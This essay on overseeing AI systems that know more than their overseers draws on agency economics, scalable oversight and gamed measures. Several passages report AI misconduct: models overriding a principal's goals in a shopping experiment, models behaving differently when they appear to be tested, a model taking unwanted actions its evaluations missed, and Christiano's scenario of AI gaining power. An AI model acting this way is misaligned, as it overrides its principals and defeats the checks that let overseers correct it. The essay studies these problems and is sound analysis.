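# Whether institutions can oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers

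## The problem of supervising someone who knows more

Expert oversight means judging and correcting people who understand a matter better than their supervisors do. Legislatures oversee central banks in this way, as boards do engineers and clients do lawyers. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, because companies and governments give AI systems work that the people responsible for it could not do themselves, or could not do in the time available.

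When a surgeon recommends replacing a heart valve, the patient can ask questions, refuse, see another doctor, and complain or sue if the operation goes badly. But the patient cannot tell from the surgeon's account whether the valve needs replacing, and will be unconscious during the operation. The patient is the *overseer*, the person or body that must judge another's work and correct it. The surgeon is the *overseen party*, and the difference between what they know about hearts is the *expertise gap*. Oversight can also be difficult when the overseer is an expert. A medical director who is herself a heart surgeon could judge any operation in her department, but if the department performs two thousand a year, she will look closely at only a few dozen. This is the *volume gap*, where there is more work than the overseer has time to examine, and an AI system can create both gaps at once.

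In government, it is normal for people to supervise others who know more than they do. The political economist Jonathan Bendor, whose work with Piotr Swistak is the subject of Stanford GSB's *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*, points out that everyone, including experts, has large gaps in their knowledge. He thinks we should accept this as a pervasive feature of modern systems. If he is right, the useful question is what an ignorant overseer must still be able to do.

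### Differing interests and hidden information

Economists treat the surgeon and the patient as a case of the *principal-agent problem*. A principal (the overseer) delegates a task to an agent (the overseen party), the two want somewhat different things, and the agent knows things that the principal does not. A surgeon who earns a fee per operation has a reason to operate. The fee would do little harm if the patient could see which operations were necessary, and the patient's ignorance would matter less if the surgeon, besides being competent, wanted only what the patient wants. It is the combination that hurts. (Since "agent" also has a meaning in computing, the word is best kept for *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting and not only by answering.)

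An overseer may not know how good a surgeon is or what a scan shows (hidden knowledge), or how much care the surgeon took once the patient was asleep (hidden action). *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article that applies agency theory and agency law to AI, describes how such problems arise before hiring and persist after the work is finished. A job candidate knows their own competence better than the employer does, and the employer may be unable to tell later whether the employee did the job well, because monitoring is expensive and performance measures can mislead. Supervision typically becomes more expensive as tasks become more complex and involve more discretion, and tasks the overseer could not perform are among those that are hard to supervise.

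Better information is also worth money to whoever has it. Suppose a homeowner values a roof repair at 200 and knows only that the job will cost the one local roofer either 60 or 100, with even odds. The roofer knows which. If the homeowner offers 60, the roofer accepts half the time, and her expected gain is ½ × (200 − 60) = 70. If she offers 100, he always accepts and she gains 100. So she offers 100, and when the job costs 60, the roofer receives 40 more than he needed to accept it. That 40 is an *agency rent*, the extra gain that a better-informed party can keep because others cannot see what it knows or does.

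How much rent an overseen party can extract depends on its rivals as well as on the expertise gap. If a second roofer with the same costs bids for the work, the price of a cheap job falls towards 60, even though the homeowner knows no more than before.

Kolt applies the analysis to AI agents using a test that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman once proposed: make a million dollars on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the methods. Profit is easy to measure but the avoidance of shady practices is not, so a capable system may use such practices to make the profit. Under common law, human agents must volunteer facts that they know, or should know, their principal would want. Holding an AI agent to that duty requires establishing what the system knows, which Kolt calls an open scientific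 question. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

Some early experimental evidence suggests that the conflict of interest is real. In a 2023 experiment, Phelps and Ranson gave the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task on behalf of a principal, and found that both overrode the principal's objectives. They summarise the experiment in the comments under Robin Hanson's essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Those models are long out of date, and a toy shopping task is weak evidence of how large the problem is. But the experiment does show that the conflict can arise without anyone designing it in.

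### Scalable oversight and the oversight gap

Developers have relied heavily on human judgment to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. As the alignment researcher Jan Leike explained in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the weakness of this method is that AI progress does not enable humans to reliably evaluate harder tasks. Raters who can no longer recognise a good answer will reward one that looks good, and Leike expects the method to start failing past a certain point.

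*Scalable oversight* is the name for attempts to get beyond that point. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) defines it by its goal, "evaluation methods that remain effective" once models reach broadly human-level performance.

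The proposals differ in what they give the overseer. The simplest is AI assistance, where a person judges a system's work while another system (or the same one) points out the flaws. Decomposition breaks a question too big for the overseer into pieces small enough to judge. According to LessWrong's page on Ought, the non-profit made this its research focus under the name "factored cognition". In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, and in nested oversight each system in a chain supervises a somewhat stronger one. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes weak-to-strong training as using a smaller model's imperfect labels to train a larger one, in the hope that the larger model will outperform the smaller.

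Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest of these. Their participants answered questions about a story under a time limit, with help from a chat assistant that made mistakes. The instructions suggested asking the assistant for quotations and checking them against the text, asking for the best arguments for and against each answer, and resetting the conversation now and then, because the assistant tended to make its later replies consistent with an early error. People working with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who hold the correct answers. Without those answers, called the *ground truth*, nobody could have told whether the participants' strategies worked.

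Anwar and colleagues see this as a basic difficulty with the whole programme, since the tasks that need scalable oversight are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate. They also ask what a human overseer should do when a system trained in this way appears to be misbehaving, a practical question that has no technical answer. A surprising recommendation from the surgeon may be a mistake or the expert judgment the patient came for.

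How much oversight a system needs and how much it receives are separate matters, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a vocabulary for keeping them apart. They write about AI companies that use AI to do their own research and development, a practice already far enough along that AI generates half of the new code at Google. An actor has oversight of that process, on their definition, to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much of this the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to supply it, which covers expertise as well as staff, time and monitoring tools. What the actor in fact supplies is the oversight achieved, and

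oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

The formula omits capacity because adding capacity closes the gap only if someone uses it. A company can employ competent reviewers and own good monitoring software, and still skip the review because it costs money or because nobody bothered.

Automation can both narrow and widen the gap. AI systems leave logs and other intermediate records that make their work easier to audit than a person's, they can be monitored continuously in ways human employees would not tolerate, and they may free researchers' time for checking. But a company that automates may also employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the familiarity with the code that lets people notice errors, and the results may involve mathematics that no one on the staff can follow. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be stronger. They propose that companies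 measure them, and they rank the measurements by effort. Tracking how researchers spend their time and listing what AI systems have permission to do are among the easiest. Assessing in retrospect how well oversight worked takes the most effort, so companies are least likely to have that measurement, even though regulators would want it most.

### Three supports

Economists who study delegation mostly assume that the overseer can eventually learn the truth, if only in part or at some expense. A homeowner, for example, can judge a roof repair by whether the roof still leaks. On that assumption, economists study how best to reward and punish the person doing the work. They have much less to offer when nobody can ever find out whether the work was good.

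Working institutions seem to have a similar dependence. Where people delegate to experts with tolerable results, at least one of three supports is usually in place:

- the overseer understands the field, or has experts it can trust;
- someone the overseer trusts can follow the expert's reasoning once the expert has explained it;
- the outcomes are visible, so that over time good work separates itself from bad.

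The patient can use all three. Another surgeon can give a second opinion. A family doctor who couldn't perform the operation can still follow the reasoning from the scan to the recommendation. A stranger can learn something about the surgeons from the hospital's survival rates, provided that its patients are about as sick as those elsewhere.

This is a generalisation from experience, not a survey result, and it depends heavily on trust, which needs some basis. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* illustrates the difficulty with a comic video called "The Expert", in which a knowledgeable man tries to explain to clueless clients why he can't give them what they want. The essay argues that the video is too optimistic because the clients have already found a real expert. Clients that clueless are at least as likely to hire someone who understands as little as they do, or someone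 who understands the problems and is happy to brush them aside. Choosing an expert takes some expertise, and in practice most overseers make up for what they lack by relying on a record of past results or on colleagues who have followed the expert's reasoning before, so trust often depends on the other two supports.

Legal duties of loyalty and candour are probably not a fourth support. To enforce them, a court has to establish what the expert knew and did, and it will rely on other experts, the expert's own explanation or the outcome.

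Powerful AI systems can weaken each of these supports. There may be no equally knowledgeable human expert to consult. A system's reasoning may be too long to follow, or its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Outcomes may arrive too late for anyone to correct mistakes. How much each support still helps is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between software, where a test takes seconds, and long-range policy.

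### What agency theory implies for AI

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the economics of delegation should make anyone more or less worried about AI. The dispute began with a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. In this scenario, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints while real security declines, and advisers persuade investors that their investments are having an impact. AI systems that seek influence for its own sake gain power, and people gradually lose the ability to control society's direction.

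Hanson, an economist, replied that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists know about agency failures. Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the activity. An overseer who gets twice as much done through an agent would then get roughly twice the value, lose roughly twice as much to rents and failures, and still come out ahead. For Christiano's scenario to hold, losses would have to grow so much faster than gains that people ended up worse off than if they had never delegated. Hanson knows of nothing in the academic literature that supports this. Economists have found that agency relations get harder when the agent's information and actions are hidden from rival agents as well as from the principal, when outcomes are noisy, when agents are unusual, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal.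 They typically model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in those models are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing abler ones.

Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists find bounded losses because they study settings in which strong institutions punish anyone who goes too far. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being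 able to restrain AI systems too, which is the point in doubt.

The deposed child rulers are weaker evidence than they seem. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the relevant comparison is how often child and adult rulers fell, since advisers also deposed plenty of adult emperors. If the rates were similar, the size of the expertise gap would not explain why the children fell. But the examples do show that someone who delegates power can lose everything, an outcome that will not appear in a theory that assumes enforceable contracts.

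Some argue that contracts with AI systems are enforceable because people would stop using systems they could not hold to their instructions, so widespread use would be a sign that enforcement works. This argument is persuasive only where people notice the breach in time. Another defence treats the "contract" as a metaphor for the motives that training gives a system, which would bind it more tightly than any court could. That defence depends on whether training produced the intended motives, and agency theory provides no way to check this.

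The models have other limits that matter more here. Economists very rarely model a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Usually both are fully rational, both have the same limitations, or the principal reasons better. Hanson's observation that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome is therefore weak evidence. The models also nearly always give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions, so they leave out catastrophes that begin with an action nobody thought of. Finally, a small change in the assumptions about effort or information can reverse a model's conclusion about which arrangement is best.

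Christiano's scenario also doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence over the years, and use them to do the damage later. Agency theory can estimate the size of a rent but doesn't cover what the recipient does with it.

So the theory neither predicts a disaster nor rules one out. Its most useful contribution is Hanson's list of aggravating conditions, which people can check one by one against real AI systems. The results will be mixed. For example, copying an AI system is cheap, which ought to increase competition and shrink the rents, but copies of one system may also coordinate unusually easily.

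### When delegation pays anyway

People hire surgeons and financial advisers without believing that these experts' interests are identical to their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when such delegation is rational. In their model, it depends on how accurate the overseen party's beliefs are, how closely its values match the overseer's, and its "reach", the range of problems and options it has access to.

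They begin with universal delegation, where the overseer would hand over any decision whatever. If the two parties share the same values, an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the exact condition, called total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the overseer's own expectation. In words, on learning that the expert expects at least t, the overseer must come to expect at least t too. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world, and a bet pays 1 for naming the right one and −1 for naming the wrong one. Alone, the overseer expects to break even. An expert who puts 80% on the first state whenever it is the true one, and 90% on the second whenever that is true, will always name the right state, so handing over the bet is worth 1.

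The requirement for delegating every decision becomes much stricter once values may differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove that an overseer would delegate every decision only if learning exactly what the other party believes and wants would lead the overseer to adopt its preferences between any two courses of action. That is close to perfect alignment, and few overseers will ever have grounds to assume it.

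Limited delegation requires far less. A forecaster might always predict correctly whether it will rain but with far too little confidence, giving a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. An overseer who knows nothing about the weather should let this forecaster handle any simple bet on rain, even knowing that the forecaster will turn down some bets that are sure to win.

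Reach can matter even when two parties are otherwise alike. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the same values and the same rule for opening boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three and two more that contain only gains. Herrmann and colleagues score each of them by the expected loss from wrong decisions minus the expected gain from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and Bob scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. The average box brings Alice winnings of about 0.67 and Bob 1.90, so Alice would do better by hiring Bob even if he acted against her interest by charging a fee of 1 per box. She would do better even by hiring an outright enemy, provided that the worst option open to the enemy is better for her than her own best. But a party with wide reach may also have access to terrible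 options that the overseer never had, and then even good alignment may not be enough.

This gives a firmer basis for Hanson's intuition that able agents are worth their cost, but only for a known kind of decision with known stakes, not for a general grant of authority. The calculation also requires the overseer to estimate the other party's accuracy, values and reach, all of which are hard to judge when the expertise gap is wide. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could learn them by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but they concede that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

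Institutions get such estimates, or manage with poor ones, in several ways. They judge experts by their results or check the reasoning behind a recommendation. Some set experts against one another, and others hire outside auditors and inspectors. A regulator short of staff may let the party it oversees certify itself. An overseer can also work through a chain of intermediate overseers, or wait for insiders, competitors and injured parties to report problems. When work arrives faster than anyone can read it, the overseer has to choose what to examine. Under any of these arrangements, it must also decide how much expertise to keep in-house.

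## Judging experts by their results

A hospital board with no doctors can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients were alive a year after surgery. Judging experts this way relies on the last of the three supports, visible outcomes, and seems to require very little of the overseer. A manager who has never sold a car can pay commission on every car sold. AI developers do something similar when they run an evaluation, in which they score a system's output on a set of tasks without considering how the system produced it.

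Good surgeons sometimes lose patients, and bad advisers sometimes pick winning stocks. To learn anything from a result, the overseer has to know what results good and bad work would have produced, so judging experts by their results takes more expertise than it appears to.

### What a result reveals about the work

Paying by results exposes the overseen party to luck, and most people demand extra pay for bearing that risk. Further evidence of what they actually did is therefore valuable, because the overseer can then reward more of the work and less of the luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, found the condition under which an extra piece of evidence helps. Let e be what the overseen party did, x the outcome, and y an additional signal such as a complaint or an inspector's note. In the notation of Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture,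 y is worthless if

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x).

The left side is the probability of x and y together, given e. On the right, the probability of y depends on x but not on e, so an overseer who already knows x learns nothing more about e from y. If the equation fails, some contract that uses both signals makes both parties better off. An extra signal is therefore valuable if and only if it adds information about what the overseen party did, a result called the *informativeness principle*.

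A signal can be useful without measuring the work directly. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's care affects how long a machine runs, but the machine can also break down because of a part outside his control. Knowing which part broke is useful, and the repairman should receive more when it was the part he doesn't control. By contrast, if locks affect only whether burglars get in, an insurer that wants householders to lock their doors can learn something from the fact that a burglary happened, and the value of the stolen goods adds nothing to that. The best policy then charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest of the loss.

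A very noisy signal still has some value, provided that it costs nothing to collect. If it is expensive, the overseer can collect it only after a bad outcome, or at random. How heavily pay should depend on a noisy result is another matter. In a simple model from Holmström's lecture, the overseen party receives a share α of the measured result, and the best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the person's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the measurement, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If rσ²c″ is 1, the share is a half. If the variance then quadruples, it drops to a fifth.

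These results assume that the overseer knows f. In the models, both parties agree on how likely each outcome is after careful work and after careless work, and the overseer is unsure only which took place. Real overseers who know less than the experts they oversee often know neither how likely the outcomes are nor whether the work was careful. A hospital board can't tell whether a 94% survival rate is good if it doesn't know what rate a competent surgeon would achieve with the same patients.

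### How many cases it takes

Even when the overseer knows what to expect, it may need a long record. Suppose one financial adviser is right 60% of the time and another 50%. A client wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good advisers, and an 80% chance of detecting this real one. The standard formula for the number of cases needed from each adviser is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385,

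where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. An adviser who makes one checkable recommendation a week needs more than seven years to produce that many. If the better adviser is right only 55% of the time, the client needs about 1,560 cases from each.

A developer can test the same AI model on thousands of cases in a day, which no one can do with a surgeon. Sample size is therefore seldom an obstacle to judging AI systems by their results when tasks have quick, checkable answers, but it remains one when outcomes are slow or rare.

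Judging experts by their results works worst when the failures are rare disasters. Suppose a careful operator of a chemical plant has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average and a careless operator has one once in 100. The careful operator has a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰) of a clean record after ten years, and the careless one has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). An overseer who initially thought an operator was equally likely to be careful or careless should be 52% confident that the operator is careful after ten years without a disaster. To tell the two apart by counting disasters, the overseer would need over a thousand years of operation from each.

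In theory, very harsh penalties could make up for the shortage of evidence. The economist James Mirrlees showed that when luck follows a normal distribution, an overseer can get almost ideal behaviour by punishing only extremely bad results. Such results are overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent person has little to fear from even a very harsh punishment. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires penalties that can grow without limit, but a company can lose no more than it owns. In the chemical plant, the evidence is also much weaker, since a disaster is only ten times more likely under the careless operator, and the punishment comes after the explosion. Regulators of dangerous industries therefore look at near misses and maintenance records, which are far more common than disasters, but they need to know the industry to interpret them.

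### Outcomes without a comparison

House sales are an unusually good way to measure what experts do with superior knowledge, because real-estate agents sell their own homes as well as their clients'. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, examined 98,038 sales in the Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 in which the agent owned the house.

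A realtor typically keeps only about 1.5% of the sale price, after sharing the commission with the buyer's realtor and their own firm. NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005) gives the example of a $300,000 house. If waiting one more week would raise the price by 3.7%, or $11,100, the owner would gain $10,434 and the realtor $167. Another week of advertising and showings may well cost the realtor more than that, so the realtor has a reason to recommend accepting the current offer.

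Realtors tend to own larger and newer houses than their neighbours, so Levitt and Syverson compared houses on the same city block and adjusted for size, age, style and the wording of the advertisements. After these adjustments, realtors' own homes sold for 3.7% more, about $7,700 on a median-priced house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. If the higher prices came from qualities the data missed, or from realtors working harder to sell their own homes, those homes should have sold faster. Realtors' greater patience could explain the pattern only if ordinary sellers discounted the future at an implausible 140% a year.

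The theory also predicts that the distortion should grow with the expertise gap. Levitt and Syverson could not observe the gap directly, so they looked for circumstances that ought to change it:

| Circumstance | Smaller expertise gap | Larger expertise gap |
|---|---|---|
| Houses on the block | most alike: 2.3% | most varied: 4.3% |
| Period | 2000–2002: 2.9% | 1992–1995: 4.9% |
| Buyer's own realtor | present: 3.3% | absent: 5.2% |

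The percentages are how much more realtors got for their own homes than for clients' comparable homes. On a block of near-identical houses, owners can learn what their own house is worth from the neighbours' sales. For the first comparison, Levitt and Syverson therefore sorted houses into 21 styles and calculated how concentrated each block was in a few of them. The second comparison relies on the spread of the internet, which gave owners access to recent sale prices. Over that period, the extra time that realtors' own homes spent on the market also fell, from more than two weeks to two and a half days. The third comparison concerns the buyer's ignorance rather than the seller's. When the buyer had no professional help, realtors got more for their own homes but not for their clients' homes.

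No single comparison would be convincing. Much else changed in the housing market during the 1990s, for example. Together the comparisons make a good case, because an alternative explanation would have to fit all of them.

The clients in this study knew the exact sale price, but they could not tell a good sale from a hasty one because they never saw the offer that would have arrived the following week.

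### When the buyer never finds out

A driver whose mechanic has replaced the brakes knows that the car now stops, but not whether the old brakes would have stopped it too. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term *credence goods* for goods and services like this repair, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. Sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance by providing more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), providing too little, or charging for something they never provided.

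This kind of fraud is hard to measure in medicine or car repair, where an unnecessary procedure may be an honest mistake or an excess of caution. It is easier to measure in taxi rides, so Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment in Athens, reported in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*. Undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, travelling in groups of three from the same starting point to the same destination. One gave only the address, in Greek. Another, also in Greek, added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either. Each passenger carried a hidden satellite logger so that the researchers could reconstruct the route and calculate the correct fare, according to the team's working paper (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011).

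*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that taxi drivers took the two passengers who admitted they did not know the way on detours about twice as long as those of the apparent locals. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers and about 5% of the others. So they matched the type of fraud to what each passenger seemed not to know. Most drivers were honest, and whether a passenger looked rich made little or no difference. The passengers could not have detected the fraud from the back seat, and the researchers detected it only because they had an independent record of the route.

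Unlike the lost tourist, a doctor who becomes a patient knows the expert's field. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studied first births in California, where doctors usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal delivery. Outside hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which both insure and treat patients, 27.4% of 2,766 physician mothers had a caesarean, compared with 29.1% of 494,077 other mothers from educated families. After adjustment for medical risk and background, physician mothers were 2.1 percentage points, or about 7%, less likely to have one. The whole difference came from caesareans that doctors decided on during labour, when the guidelines are often ambiguous and there is no time for a second opinion.

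HMO-owned hospitals have the opposite incentive, because the insurer pays for the surgery. Mothers who weren't physicians had fewer caesareans there (26.1%) than in other hospitals, while physician mothers had about the same rate in both once Johnson and Rehavi adjusted for risk. Physician mothers and their babies also had fewer complications than other mothers and babies. The pattern suggests that financial incentives affect treatment mainly when patients can't judge the advice. However, the HMO comparison is based on only 520 physician mothers.

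Frakes, Gruber and Jena reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (2021). They compared the care that doctors and other patients received in the US Military Health System across many recommended and discouraged treatments. The doctors' care followed the guidelines only slightly more often, and not for every treatment. These results may differ from the childbirth findings because military doctors are on salary and so have less to gain from a patient's ignorance, or because childbirth is a special case. If the results hold for medicine in general, closing the expertise gap between doctors and patients would remove only a small part of poor care. The rest would come from habit, limited resources or the state of medical knowledge.

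### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Even in forecasting, where every prediction can eventually be compared with an outcome, an overseer may be unable to tell real experts from charlatans. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain each day to an overseer who knows no meteorology. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that, under broad conditions, no test will pass real experts and fail charlatans.

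The overseer chooses a test that ends after a fixed number of days and depends only on the forecasts and the weather. To be fair to experts, the test must give anyone who announces the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni showed that a charlatan can then also pass about 95% of the time, whatever the weather, by choosing forecasts at random according to a suitable recipe.

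The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. A forecaster who knows the probability distribution from which Nature draws the weather can announce its probabilities and pass 95% of the time, because the test guarantees that pass rate to an expert. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy Nature could adopt. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them, and a forecaster can use it without knowing which one Nature has chosen.

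In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to "future-independent" tests with no fixed end. In these tests, a decision to fail a forecaster on a given day depends only on the forecasts up to that day.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because it applies only if the charlatan knows the test in advance and can randomise, and if the overseer cannot rule out any pattern of weather beforehand. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra also found a test that a charlatan could be sure of passing only by solving problems believed to be beyond any practical computer. An overseer who knows enough meteorology to exclude some weather patterns can sometimes design a test that charlatans fail, so a little expertise may help the overseer more than a longer record would.

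An overseer without that knowledge can compare several forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, an overseer can identify the informed one by comparing how much probability each gave to what happened, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart obtained a related result for several forecasters. Both results require at least one forecaster to be informed, because otherwise the comparison shows only who was luckier.

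### Gamed measures

Sandroni's charlatan passes the test without affecting the weather, but most parties under oversight can also affect what the overseer measures. Holmström's lecture describes the milder form of this problem, in which a job has two parts and only one is easy to measure. A salesperson on commission will neglect the firm's reputation if selling takes time away from maintaining it. The remedy is to lower the commission. If the firm cannot measure reputation at all, and both tasks compete for the same hours, the best commission may be zero, even though the firm can count sales perfectly.

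The US bank Wells Fargo tightened its sales goals and measured branch managers' performance daily, and some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Those accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

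Volkswagen built cheating into its cars. US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, at a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

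Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions with portable instruments on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the California regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but when the regulator retested them, emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with approval of its next diesel models at stake, the company admitted what the software did. The university researchers could detect the excess emissions without reading the software or understanding how it worked, because they had an instrument they could trust and a test that the car would not detect.

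### AI systems that respond to the tester

AI systems can pick up similar cues without being programmed to. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models change their answers according to who seems to be asking. The researchers gave two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people. A quarter were well-known figures in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. The tasks, which had nothing to do with the user's identity, included predicting how the model itself would act in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, grading an answer and handling a borderline request.

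When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said they would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. They also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. A few individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the character training of Claude, the model's confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Her name also lowered that confidence in 22 of 24 models from several developers. Another model reacted most strongly to other people, so testers can't solve this by avoiding a short list of names.

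These changes are small, and Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone intended them. They measured answers to fixed questions, not performance on critical work. But the changes are hard to see. The Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of the reasoning they examined. In a comparison across versions, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in less than 3%, yet the shifts in behaviour persisted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

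An evaluation that uses invented names may therefore miss how a model treats a real minister or executive. A safety researcher who tests a model under their own name could see more cautious behaviour than the public does, just as passengers in Athens who seemed local got shorter rides. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, argues that testers should sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Krywko reports both views in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

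A test can also fail because its designers did not anticipate the behaviour that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI evaluated the model before allowing limited internal use, but staff then saw it take unwanted actions that the evaluations had not captured, in some cases through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

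OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use. Monitored use is like measuring the car on the road, which found what the laboratory had missed. It also lets some failures happen in order to learn about them, which is reasonable when a company can contain and reverse the mistakes. For the rare disaster that it could not reverse, the overseer has to find the fault in the work before there is a result to judge.

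## Checking an expert's reasoning

A second engineer can check the calculations for a bridge and find mistakes before anyone builds it. Overseers who check reasoning this way don't have to wait for an outcome, but they need someone they trust who can follow the reasoning. That person often knows less about the subject than the expert does. Checking can still work, because following an argument often takes much less skill than inventing it.

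### Why checking can be easier than producing

To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, a person can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If an expert says the answer is 83 × 97, the person can confirm it with one multiplication. For a number with several hundred digits, finding the factors may take an enormous computation, but a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second. The person checking also doesn't need to know how the expert found the factors, or whether the expert is honest.

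Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to discover. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians looked for a proof for over 350 years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts how several mathematicians checked the proof that Andrew Wiles presented in June 1993. After two months, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor. Checking the proof was far easier than discovering it, but it still took months and only specialists could do it.

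Checking an open-ended judgment can take about as much work as making it. Suppose a consultant advises a city to close one of its two hospitals. No short calculation can confirm the advice, so a reviewer would have to estimate future demand, guess how the staff would react and decide how much weight to give longer journeys, which is most of the work that went into the report. The consultant's worst mistake may also be failing to consider an option, which would then not appear in the reasoning.

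Claims that something does not exist are hard to check for a similar reason. One bug refutes the claim that a program has none, but a reviewer who finds no bug may have looked in the wrong places.

### How many errors reviewers find

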